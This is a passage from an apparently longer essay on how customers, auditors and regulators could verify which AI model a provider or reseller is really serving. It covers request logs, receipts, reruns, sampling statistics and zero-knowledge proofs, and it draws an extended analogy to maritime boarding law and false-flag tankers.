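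A record of individual answers would be closer to check-mate. Although a model can be in many places, each answer comes from one system at one moment. OpenAI could store a hash of every request it received together with the answer it returned. A customer who had bought GPT-5 through a reseller could then make the following query, which is hypothetical:

1. The customer's software adds a random number to the request, so that no other request is identical.
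2. When the answer arrives, the software hashes the request and answer together.
3. It sends the hash directly to OpenAI, which looks for a match and replies "true" or "false".

If the reseller had answered with GLM-4-9B, OpenAI would find no matching entry. The reseller could create one by forwarding the request to GPT-5, but it would then have to pay for GPT-5's answer and return it, which removes the reason for cheating.

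A signed receipt would do a similar job. OpenAI would sign the hash, the model version and the time, and send the signature back with the answer. But the receipt travels through the reseller, which could drop it and say its software doesn't support receipts. A customer who asks OpenAI directly doesn't need the reseller's help.

As with attested answers, either method would wrongly flag an honest chatbot company that edits questions or answers before passing them on. The company would have to keep its own record linking the original and edited versions, and the patient would have to trust that record. Until such records were common, "doubtful" would be the right reply for many unmatched answers.

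Asking would also have a drawback, as it did for *Cornwall*. OpenAI would learn from a match which account had supplied the answer, and might close that account if its owner wasn't allowed to resell access. Customers who use shadow APIs because OpenAI doesn't sell in their country might prefer not to ask, so the query would probably protect authorised buyers best.

### When the developer is the claimant

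OpenAI's record is independent evidence about a reseller, but not about OpenAI itself. If customers suspected that OpenAI had quietly replaced GPT-5 with a smaller model, they would be relying on OpenAI to check its own record.

A public append-only log would limit what a developer could do with those files. People can add entries to such a log, but nobody can change or remove an old one without being caught. The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on until a single hash covers the whole log. Outsiders save that hash, so if the operator later altered an entry, the recalculated hash would no longer match the saved one.

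A customer can check that an entry is in a log of about a billion entries using 960 bytes of hashes. Each round of pairing halves the number of hashes, so a log of that size has 30 rounds, and the customer needs one neighbouring 32-byte hash from each. Web browsers already use logs of this kind to catch companies that issue security certificates to the wrong people.

A log could hold hashes of answers, or timestamped commitments to weights and settings that *The Invisible Editorial Layer* proposed. If outsiders compared the final hashes they had received, OpenAI couldn't show a regulator one history and its customers another. But the log would also preserve false entries, for example if OpenAI recorded "full precision" beside every answer from a compressed model.

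Token counts could expose some of these lies. Suppose a cloud company has a licence to run a private model on 100 servers, and each server can produce at most 50 million tokens a day. If the company bills its customers for 8 billion tokens in a day, at least 3 billion came from unlicensed copies or from another model. The same comparison could expose a reseller that sells more GPT-5 tokens than it buys. This check is crude, because a company that replaced a tenth of its answers with another model's could stay within its limit. It also requires honest sales figures, which an auditor could demand from a cloud company but hardly from the anonymous individuals who run most shadow APIs.

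### Rerunning the request

An auditor who has the same weights can test whether an entry is true by doing the calculation again. The check has four steps:

1. The provider records each request in full, with its system prompt, settings and answer, and publishes a hash of these records.
2. The auditor then chooses some requests at random, and the provider hands over the records for them.
3. The auditor runs the declared model on each request and its recorded answer.
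4. The auditor compares the results with the provider's.

The provider must publish the hash before it learns which requests the auditor will choose. Otherwise it could answer every customer with a cheaper model, then run the claimed model only on the requests the auditor chose. Customers also need receipts so they can tell if the provider left their requests out of the records.

Checking an answer is faster than producing it. A model normally writes one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. The auditor already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens together.

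The auditor can't demand identical numbers, even from an honest provider, because computers round as they calculate, and so the order of additions affects the result. If a computer keeps three significant figures, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Different chips, or the same chip serving a different number of customers, may add the same numbers in a different order.

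These differences are usually too small to change many words. Suppose a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.600 as the next word. The server draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "cat" if the number is below 0.600. An auditor's machine might calculate 0.601 instead. If it uses the same random number, the two machines disagree only when that number falls between 0.600 and 0.601, or once in 1,000 draws on average. A compressed copy might calculate 0.650 and disagree once in 20 draws. Over 300 tokens with similar differences, the auditor would expect 0.3 disagreements with an honest provider and 15 with the compressed copy.

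DiFR, the test by Karvonen and colleagues described earlier, uses shared random numbers in this way, which helps explain how it can detect 4-bit compression from a single long paragraph. Without shared numbers, the auditor can only judge whether a word was plausible, not whether it was the right one. This is much weaker evidence, which is why API-TAIL needed 200 answers. The provider shouldn't choose the random numbers, because it could search for ones that made a cheaper model's words look correct. They could instead come from a hash of the request and a number the customer supplies.

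A provider can also record part of the model's internal calculation. TOPLOC, a method Prime Intellect published in 2025, keeps a compressed record of the largest internal values. The record takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, whereas storing the values in full for Llama 3.1 8B would take about 262,000 bytes. In its developers' tests, TOPLOC caught every change to the model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms. The true error rates are unlikely to be zero, but these results suggest they are low on ordinary hardware.

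If only internal records are checked, a provider could still cheat by having a small model write the answer, then running the large model over the finished text to produce a genuine-looking record. This would cost the provider less than writing the answer with the large model. Checking the answer against the shared random numbers would expose this, because the small model would often choose words that the large one wouldn't have chosen with the same numbers.

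The greatest difficulty is finding an auditor who has the weights. Anyone can rerun a request to a Llama model because its weights are public. For GPT-5, OpenAI could audit its licensed partners, but an outside body would need a copy of the weights to audit OpenAI. OpenAI would worry about theft, and the auditor would have to keep each old version for as long as customers might dispute its answers. The auditor would also have to read the requests it checked. A hospital might allow this for invented test cases but not for patients' records, and a provider that could tell the two apart might run the claimed model only on the test cases.

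### How many requests to check

An auditor doesn't need to rerun much of the traffic. If a provider swaps a share *s* of its requests, and the auditor checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one swap is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

If the provider swaps the model on 10 per cent of requests, one check misses the fraud 90 per cent of the time, assuming that a check always detects a swap and never flags an honest answer. The probability that 22 checks all miss it is 0.9²², or about 0.098, so 22 checks find a swap about 90 per cent of the time. Using 29 checks raises this to 95 per cent.

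| Share of requests swapped | Checks for a 90% chance of detection | Checks for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 5 |
| 10% | 22 | 29 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 |

Twenty-nine checks work about as well for a provider that answers a million requests a day as for one that answers a thousand. At a million a day, the auditor would rerun 0.003 per cent of the traffic.

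Checks can miss swaps or raise false alarms. Missed swaps are easier to deal with, because the auditor can run more checks. If each check recognised only 80 per cent of swaps, the auditor would need 36 checks instead of 29. False alarms do more damage, because every extra check adds another chance of wrongly accusing an honest provider. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, 29 checks would raise at least one alarm against an honest provider about 25 per cent of the time, and with a rate of 0.1 per cent, about 3 per cent of the time. An auditor should therefore have somebody else rerun a suspicious request on different hardware before making an accusation.

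Each customer that cares about the result also needs its own sample of its requests checked, and an audit of the provider's traffic as a whole can't replace it. Suppose a hospital sends one in every 10,000 of a provider's requests, and the provider swaps the model for all of the hospital's requests and nobody else's. Twenty-nine checks spread across all customers would have only a 0.3 per cent chance of finding a swap. The hospital would find the fraud by having just one of its own requests checked.

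### Proofs that keep the weights secret

Zero-knowledge proofs could let outsiders check OpenAI's claim about which model it is running without receiving GPT-5's weights. OpenAI would first publish a commitment to the weights, which, like a hash, fixes them without revealing them. For each answer to be checked, it would then produce a proof that the committed weights, applied to that request, gave that result. This would remove the need for an auditor to hold a copy of the weights and rerun the model.

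*AI Identification* relied on proofs of this kind, and put the limit for current tools at about 50 million weights at most. Specialised systems have gone well beyond that by using commitments that are easier to handle inside a proof than an ordinary hash. In 2024 the developers of one such system, zkLLM, reported proving a calculation by a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes.

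Fifteen minutes is far too long to add to every answer, since the answer itself takes seconds. Even a system ten times as fast would keep a customer waiting for a minute and a half. But a provider could send its answers immediately and prove only those that an auditor later chose at random. At zkLLM's speed, 29 proofs would take a little over seven hours on one machine. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model 50 times larger would need about 15 days, which is long but not unreasonable for an occasional audit.

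The provider would also have to adapt the model, because these proofs use whole-number arithmetic and the chips that run large models normally don't. The proved calculation would differ slightly from the one that produced the customer's answer and might occasionally produce a different word. The auditor could accept small differences, as with rerunning, or the provider could serve customers the whole-number version. Customers should then test that version before relying on it, since its answers may be slightly worse.

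## Inspection, and what follows a false claim

Records and proofs let outsiders check a claim from a distance. A boarding party can examine the ship itself, but international law limits who may send one. On the high seas, normally only a ship's flag state has authority over it, a rule known as exclusive jurisdiction. A French naval officer therefore has no general right to search a Panamanian tanker there.

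### When a warship may board

Article 110 of the Convention on the Law of the Sea makes exceptions that let a warship's captain board a foreign merchant ship on reasonable suspicion of piracy, slave trading or, in some cases, illegal broadcasting. The captain may also board on reasonable suspicion about the ship's identity, either that it has no nationality or that it has the warship's own nationality while flying a foreign flag or refusing to show one.

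A ship that no state has registered is stateless, meaning it has no nationality. A certificate from a fake registry doesn't count as registration. A stateless ship has no flag state that can object to a boarding.

The procedure becomes more intrusive step by step:

1. **Suspicion.** The captain needs reasonable grounds before sending anyone across.
2. **Papers.** An officer goes to the ship by boat and checks its right to fly its flag.
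3. **Search.** If the papers don't settle the matter, the party may examine the ship further, taking care to cause as little trouble as possible.
4. **Compensation.** If the suspicion was unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, the ship is entitled to compensation for any loss or damage.

If a captain boards a ship for good reasons but turns out to be wrong, his government may still have to pay. This discourages careless boardings without making captains wait until they are certain.

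The suspicion also has to be genuine. In 2002 a French frigate intercepted the *Winner*, a Cambodian ship suspected of carrying drugs. France later argued that it could have boarded the ship as possibly stateless. The European Court of Human Rights rejected this in 2010, because the frigate had left Brest specifically to intercept the *Winner*.

### Tankers with false flags

The French navy boarded the tanker *Boracay* off western France on 27 September 2025, suspecting that it carried Russian oil. *La France inflige un an de prison au capitaine d'un pétrolier* (Leclerc, 2026) reports that the navy first told the crew it was going to check the ship's nationality. An hour later the crew raised the flag of Benin. The captain, Chen Zhangjie, said he hadn't raised it earlier because it was raining. But Benin had already told France that it had no tankers on its register.

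France let the ship and crew go within days. In March 2026 a court in Brest sentenced Chen in his absence to a year in prison and a €150,000 fine for failing to obey orders to stop. The Moscow Times' *French Court Sentences Russia-Linked Tanker Captain* (2026) reports that his lawyer argued a French court had no jurisdiction because the ship had been in international waters, and that Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, called the boarding "piracy".

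A year later France treated another tanker more severely. *DF Peak* also claimed to be from Benin, but Equasis, a public database of ships, marked this as false. The navy boarded the ship about 450 nautical miles south of Réunion, confirmed that it had no valid registration, and escorted it to the island. The Maritime Executive's *France Releases Stateless Tanker DF Peak After $1M Fine* (2026) reports that France held the ship for six weeks. The $1 million figure comes from local media. The Brussels Times' *Suspected Russian ghost tanker to be released, owner fined* (2026) reports that prosecutors did not disclose the amount.

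The EU's naval forces had less power over *Soufia 1*, which a Spanish boarding party inspected in the Arabian Sea on 1 December 2026. The master cooperated, and the party photographed the registration documents. After consulting others, the EU force confirmed that the ship had no valid flag, then let it continue. gCaptain's *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding* (2026) explains that Article 110 allows a warship to verify a ship's nationality but doesn't by itself allow seizing it for breaking sanctions.

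| Ship and date of boarding | Evidence against its flag | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| *Boracay*, September 2025 | Benin had no tankers on its register | Released within days; captain convicted in his absence |
| *Skipper*, December 2025 | Guyana said the ship wasn't on its register | Seized by the United States; court dismissed the claim to keep it |
| *DF Peak*, October 2026 | Equasis listed its Benin flag as false | Held for six weeks; owner fined |
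| *Soufia 1*, December 2026 | Checks of its papers and further consultations | Released |

*DF Peak* and *Soufia 1* both turned out to be stateless, so the difference in their treatment had little to do with the evidence. French law makes it an offence to fail to prove a ship's flag, so prosecutors could charge the owner. The EU force was carrying out a check, but said the information could support sanctions or action at the ship's next port.

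American forces boarded the *Skipper* under a court's seizure warrant over its part in the sanctioned oil trade, and the government then tried to keep the ship permanently. On 4 December 2026, Judge Carl Nichols dismissed the government's claim to the ship and its Venezuelan oil (Morales, 2026, *Setback for Trump in U.S. Court Over Skipper Oil Tanker*), a year after the seizure (The Maritime Executive, 2026, *Court Dismisses US Forfeiture Claim for Oil Tanker Seized off Venezuela*). A false flag can justify boarding a ship, but a government needs a separate legal basis to keep it.

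A false flag may cost the owner more through detention than through the fine. If *DF Peak* could have earned $30,000 a day, its six weeks in detention cost the owner another $1.26 million. Owners still seem willing to pay and keep sailing. *France*, the law firm Duane Morris' notes on these cases, reports that the owner of the *Deyna* admitted having no evidence of its flag and paid a fine to get the ship back. The *Tagor* was released on similar terms after about a month, according to The Maritime Executive's *France Fines and Releases Shadow Fleet Tanker Held for a Month*.

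Boarding a ship doesn't necessarily reveal who owns it. The tanker *Bella 1* took the Russian flag and the name *Marinera* during a weeks-long chase by the US Coast Guard. American forces seized it south of Iceland in January 2026, and the US government later sold it for scrap along with another tanker. MarineLink's *US Sells Seized Tankers for Scrap* (2026) quotes the head of the company that bought them as saying "we weren't really sure who previously owned them".

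The French and EU boarding parties were checking nationality. None of the three ships they boarded was using another ship's identity, as tankers with scrapped ships' numbers do. To catch such a tanker, an inspector would have to compare the hull with independent records of the original ship, such as its builder's plans or engine numbers. Asking the flag state whether the name was on its register might not expose the false identity, because the answer could be yes.

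### Refusing to recognise a flag

A valid flag protects a tanker from most boardings at sea. EU Insider's *Europe Agrees to Board More Shadow-Fleet Tankers* reports Ukrainian warnings that more ships carrying Russian oil are switching to the Russian flag, and says Russia's navy escorts some of them. On 4 December 2026, more than 20 countries agreed in Paris to board more suspect ships. gCaptain's *More Than 20 Nations Agree to Step Up Boardings* (2026) notes that the agreement gave those countries no new legal authority to seize ships.

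Cavalcanti de Mello Filho argues that existing international law also lets other states refuse to recognise a flag state's exclusive jurisdiction over dangerous ships that it knowingly shelters and refuses to control. International law gives the flag state this jurisdiction so that somebody will control the ship and protect other countries from it. The registration would remain valid, but the flag would no longer prevent another state from enforcing the law against the ship.

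The *Saiga* ruling is the main obstacle, because the tribunal held that Guinea couldn't refuse to recognise the ship's flag for lack of a genuine link. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho thinks the tribunal confused whether a registration is valid with whether other states must respect the exclusive jurisdiction that comes with it. He also disputes its reading of the treaty's history. A draft had made recognition depend on a genuine link, and a conference in 1958 deleted those words. El Salvador had proposed the deletion to protect each state's right to register ships as it chose, which doesn't show that the conference meant to protect states that wouldn't control their ships.

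His historical examples are less convincing. In 1826 Britain authorised the seizure of armed Greek merchant ships because Greece couldn't stop them from attacking others. In 1854 France refused to recognise a Swiss maritime flag because Switzerland, with no coast, couldn't control or protect ships. In both cases the problem was a state's inability to control ships, and the British order described the Greek authorities as willing. If these precedents justify refusing recognition, they justify it for weak registries as well as complicit ones.

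This would be risky for lawful shipping. Most of the world fleet sails under open registries, and a government could call a rival's registry complicit as an excuse to stop its trade. Other governments might retaliate in the same way. A shipowner who had followed every rule could then have a ship detained because of how its flag state had treated another owner's ship.

Cavalcanti de Mello Filho therefore recommends reporting individual ships to the flag state first and raising the matter with senior officials, who may not know what a private company is doing in their country's name. Those officials may also have little to lose by cooperating. The Cook Islands registry attracted about 50 ageing tankers in 2024, but the government expected to earn only NZ$66,000 a year from it. This procedure reduces the risk of a mistake, though each government would still decide for itself when another had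 failed.

### Inspection in port

A country has much more power over a foreign ship that wants to use its ports than over one passing through its territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles from the coast. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea gives ships a right of innocent passage through that sea, but a ship entering port has to meet the port's conditions. Port-state control is the inspection of foreign ships by the country they visit.

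Inspectors usually start by checking the ship's certificates and general condition. If they find clear grounds for concern, they can examine the ship in detail and detain it until the owner fixes serious defects. European countries and Canada coordinate inspections and share the results under a 1982 agreement, the Paris Memorandum of Understanding. High-risk ships are due for inspection about every six months, while low-risk ships can go two or three years between inspections.

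Port states also apply the main safety treaties to ships whose flag states never joined them. An owner gains less by choosing a lenient flag, because inspectors in Rotterdam will hold the ship to the same standard as other ships.

Port inspections can still miss a false identity, as they did with the ships the broadcaster NRK investigated. An inspector looking for faulty lifeboats may see that the number on the hull matches the papers and check no further. Shadow vessels also avoid strict ports by transferring their oil to other ships at sea.

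### When a false flag was lawful

The penalties described so far apply where flying a false flag is illegal, which it usually wasn't for the disguised raiders. Under the customary law of naval war, a warship could fly a neutral or enemy flag to approach or escape an enemy, as long as it showed its own flag before opening fire. *Ramb I*'s crew raised the Italian flag three minutes before they fired on *Leander*. *Kormoran*'s survivors said they had also raised their own flag before firing.

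Britain used the same ruse in March 1942, when the destroyer *Campbeltown* approached the German-held French port of Saint-Nazaire under a German flag. Its crew raised the British flag in its place when the fighting started. British merchant crews could also disguise their ships. The Merchant Shipping Act of 1894 allowed the government to confiscate a foreign ship that flew British colours, but exempted a ship trying to escape capture.

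The modern rules still permit false flags at sea but forbid some disguises altogether. A warship may never pose as a hospital ship, for example, because attackers would stop sparing real ones if they couldn't trust the markings.

Detmers, *Kormoran*'s captain, was allowed to call his ship the *Straat Malakka*, so a penalty could not have deterred him. *Sydney* could protect itself only by checking the name from a safe distance. AI buyers are in a similar position if a contract lets the provider substitute another model without notice. They are hardly better off if substitution is illegal but the seller is anonymous or in a country that won't enforce the law.

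Inspectors can also hide their identity. A regulator that buys access to a model under its own name may get special treatment, so it can buy through an ordinary account to see what customers get.

### Who can inspect an AI provider

A ship inspector examines the same ship that will leave port, but an AI auditor may examine one copy of a model while customers' requests go to another.

Most AI inspections would also take place over a network. *Law of the sea*, from the cyber defence research centre CCDCOE, raises the question of whether a state could exercise the right of visit at sea by cyber means. A remote visit would disturb the crew less, but the inspectors would have to trust the ship's computers.

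The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a procedure similar to Article 110 for general-purpose models. Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can ask the developer for documents. If these aren't enough to judge whether the developer has complied, Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint independent experts. It can also investigate a model that may pose a serious risk across the EU.

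These enforcement powers date from August 2026. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But article 92 doesn't require the developer to show that it is giving the Commission access to the same model and configuration that customers use. The Commission could check by buying answers anonymously and comparing them with those from the model it is evaluating.

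Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An annual audit could easily miss a substitution. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, so an audit that summer would have covered only the first. The law also applies to developers rather than resellers, so auditing OpenAI wouldn't show which model a reseller was selling as GPT-5.

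Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors even sooner, by 31 December 2026. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know what to measure the companies against.

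None of the three arrangements appears to require a check that the audited model is the one customers get. Auditors could add one fairly cheaply by following the same steps as a boarding officer:

1. **Suspicion.** The auditor buys answers through ordinary accounts and compares them with answers from the audited model.
2. **Papers.** If they differ, the auditor asks for the provider's records of which weights and settings it was using at the time.
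3. **Search.** If the records don't explain the difference, the auditor reruns some of the requests or asks for attestation from the servers that handled them.
4. **Compensation.** If the provider was honest, whoever ordered the inspection pays for the disruption.

The last step would matter because honest providers sometimes fail behavioural tests. Without it, a competitor could use complaints to send auditors into a rival's offices. But a small customer with a well-founded suspicion shouldn't face a large bill, so a regulator would be better placed to pay.

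A regular audit shouldn't require a suspicion first, just as auditors check companies' accounts without one. The auditor could test a random sample of customers' requests every year and keep the more intrusive search for cases where the sample looked wrong.

### Suing over the wrong model

Existing law covers many false claims about models. A seller who agrees to supply GPT-5 but supplies GLM-4-9B has broken the contract. In Britain, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires digital content to match the trader's description. EU law prohibits misleading consumers about a product's main characteristics, and the US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices. OpenAI could probably also sue a reseller for using its trademark to sell somebody else's model.

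The customer still has to prove what happened. A fingerprint that points to GLM-4-9B may persuade a court that something was wrong, but the provider can reply that its system prompt or sampling settings changed the answers. The provider may also have promised very little by giving only a model's name. If it sells "GPT-5" without mentioning precision, it can argue that a compressed copy is still GPT-5. That argument would be harder to make if it had advertised "full precision".

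Loss can be difficult to prove too. A researcher who spent $200 on false GPT-5 answers might get the $200 back, but that wouldn't pay for repeating the experiments or correcting a published paper. A large buyer can deal with this in advance by writing more into the contract:

- the exact version, numerical precision and safeguards
- notice before the provider changes any of them
- records that the buyer can inspect later
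- a fixed payment for each undisclosed substitution

The payment has to reflect the chance of getting caught. Suppose a provider saves $20,000 a month by substituting a cheaper model, and the buyer's tests have a 10 per cent chance each month of producing proof that would stand up in court. Cheating pays on average unless the penalty exceeds:

$20,000 / 0.10 = $200,000

Better tests would allow a smaller penalty. If the chance of proof rose to 80 per cent, $25,000 would be enough. Courts may refuse to enforce a payment that is out of proportion to the buyer's interest in the contract, so a buyer can't rely on demanding millions to make up for weak tests.

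Penalties are much less effective against the mostly anonymous resellers that Zhang and colleagues studied. A customer who proved fraud would have nobody to sue, and the operator could reopen under another name the next day. The customer may also not want to explain to a court why it was using an unofficial service.

### Buyers that turn unverified models away

A large buyer can reject a provider, as a port can refuse entry to a ship. A hospital group, for example, could buy only from providers whose servers attest to the model they are running. It wouldn't need a new law or permission from the country where the provider is based. As in port-state control, it could apply the same rule to every provider, so a company would gain nothing by registering where the rules were weakest.

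Cloud companies could act as ports too, because many resellers rent servers from them. A host normally knows who pays the bill, even when the reseller's customers don't. It could require anyone who sells access to a named model to prove either that the developer has authorised the sale or that the published weights are on the machine. Proving which weights are loaded would need attestation or some other check, because a host that only rents out a server may not be able to see what the reseller has put on it.

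If a few large buyers set such conditions, honest providers would have a reason to supply signed evidence of which model is running. Smaller customers could then ask for it without paying for a system of their own.

Large buyers could also share their test results, as port states do. If five hospitals each tested a provider once a month, together they would have 60 results a year. They would have to include the date, version and settings with each result, because a provider that failed in March might have fixed the problem by June. They would also need to let the provider answer an accusation before they all stopped buying from it.

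Strict conditions can also keep out honest companies. A small provider may run exactly the model it advertises but be unable to afford new hardware or an annual audit. Buyers could accept cheaper evidence for low-risk work, such as signed logs and occasional reruns, and require attestation for work involving patient records. Otherwise, only a few large companies might remain in the market, and buyers would find it harder to stop using one that cheated.

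Some trade would go elsewhere, just as shadow tankers transfer oil at sea instead of entering a strict port. Customers who choose a reseller because it is cheap, or because the developer doesn't sell in their country, are unlikely to insist on attestation. Universities and journals could reach some of them by requiring researchers to say where they bought access and to keep the raw answers. Most of the papers that Zhang and colleagues traced to shadow APIs had passed peer review, so editors had a chance to ask where the researchers bought access.
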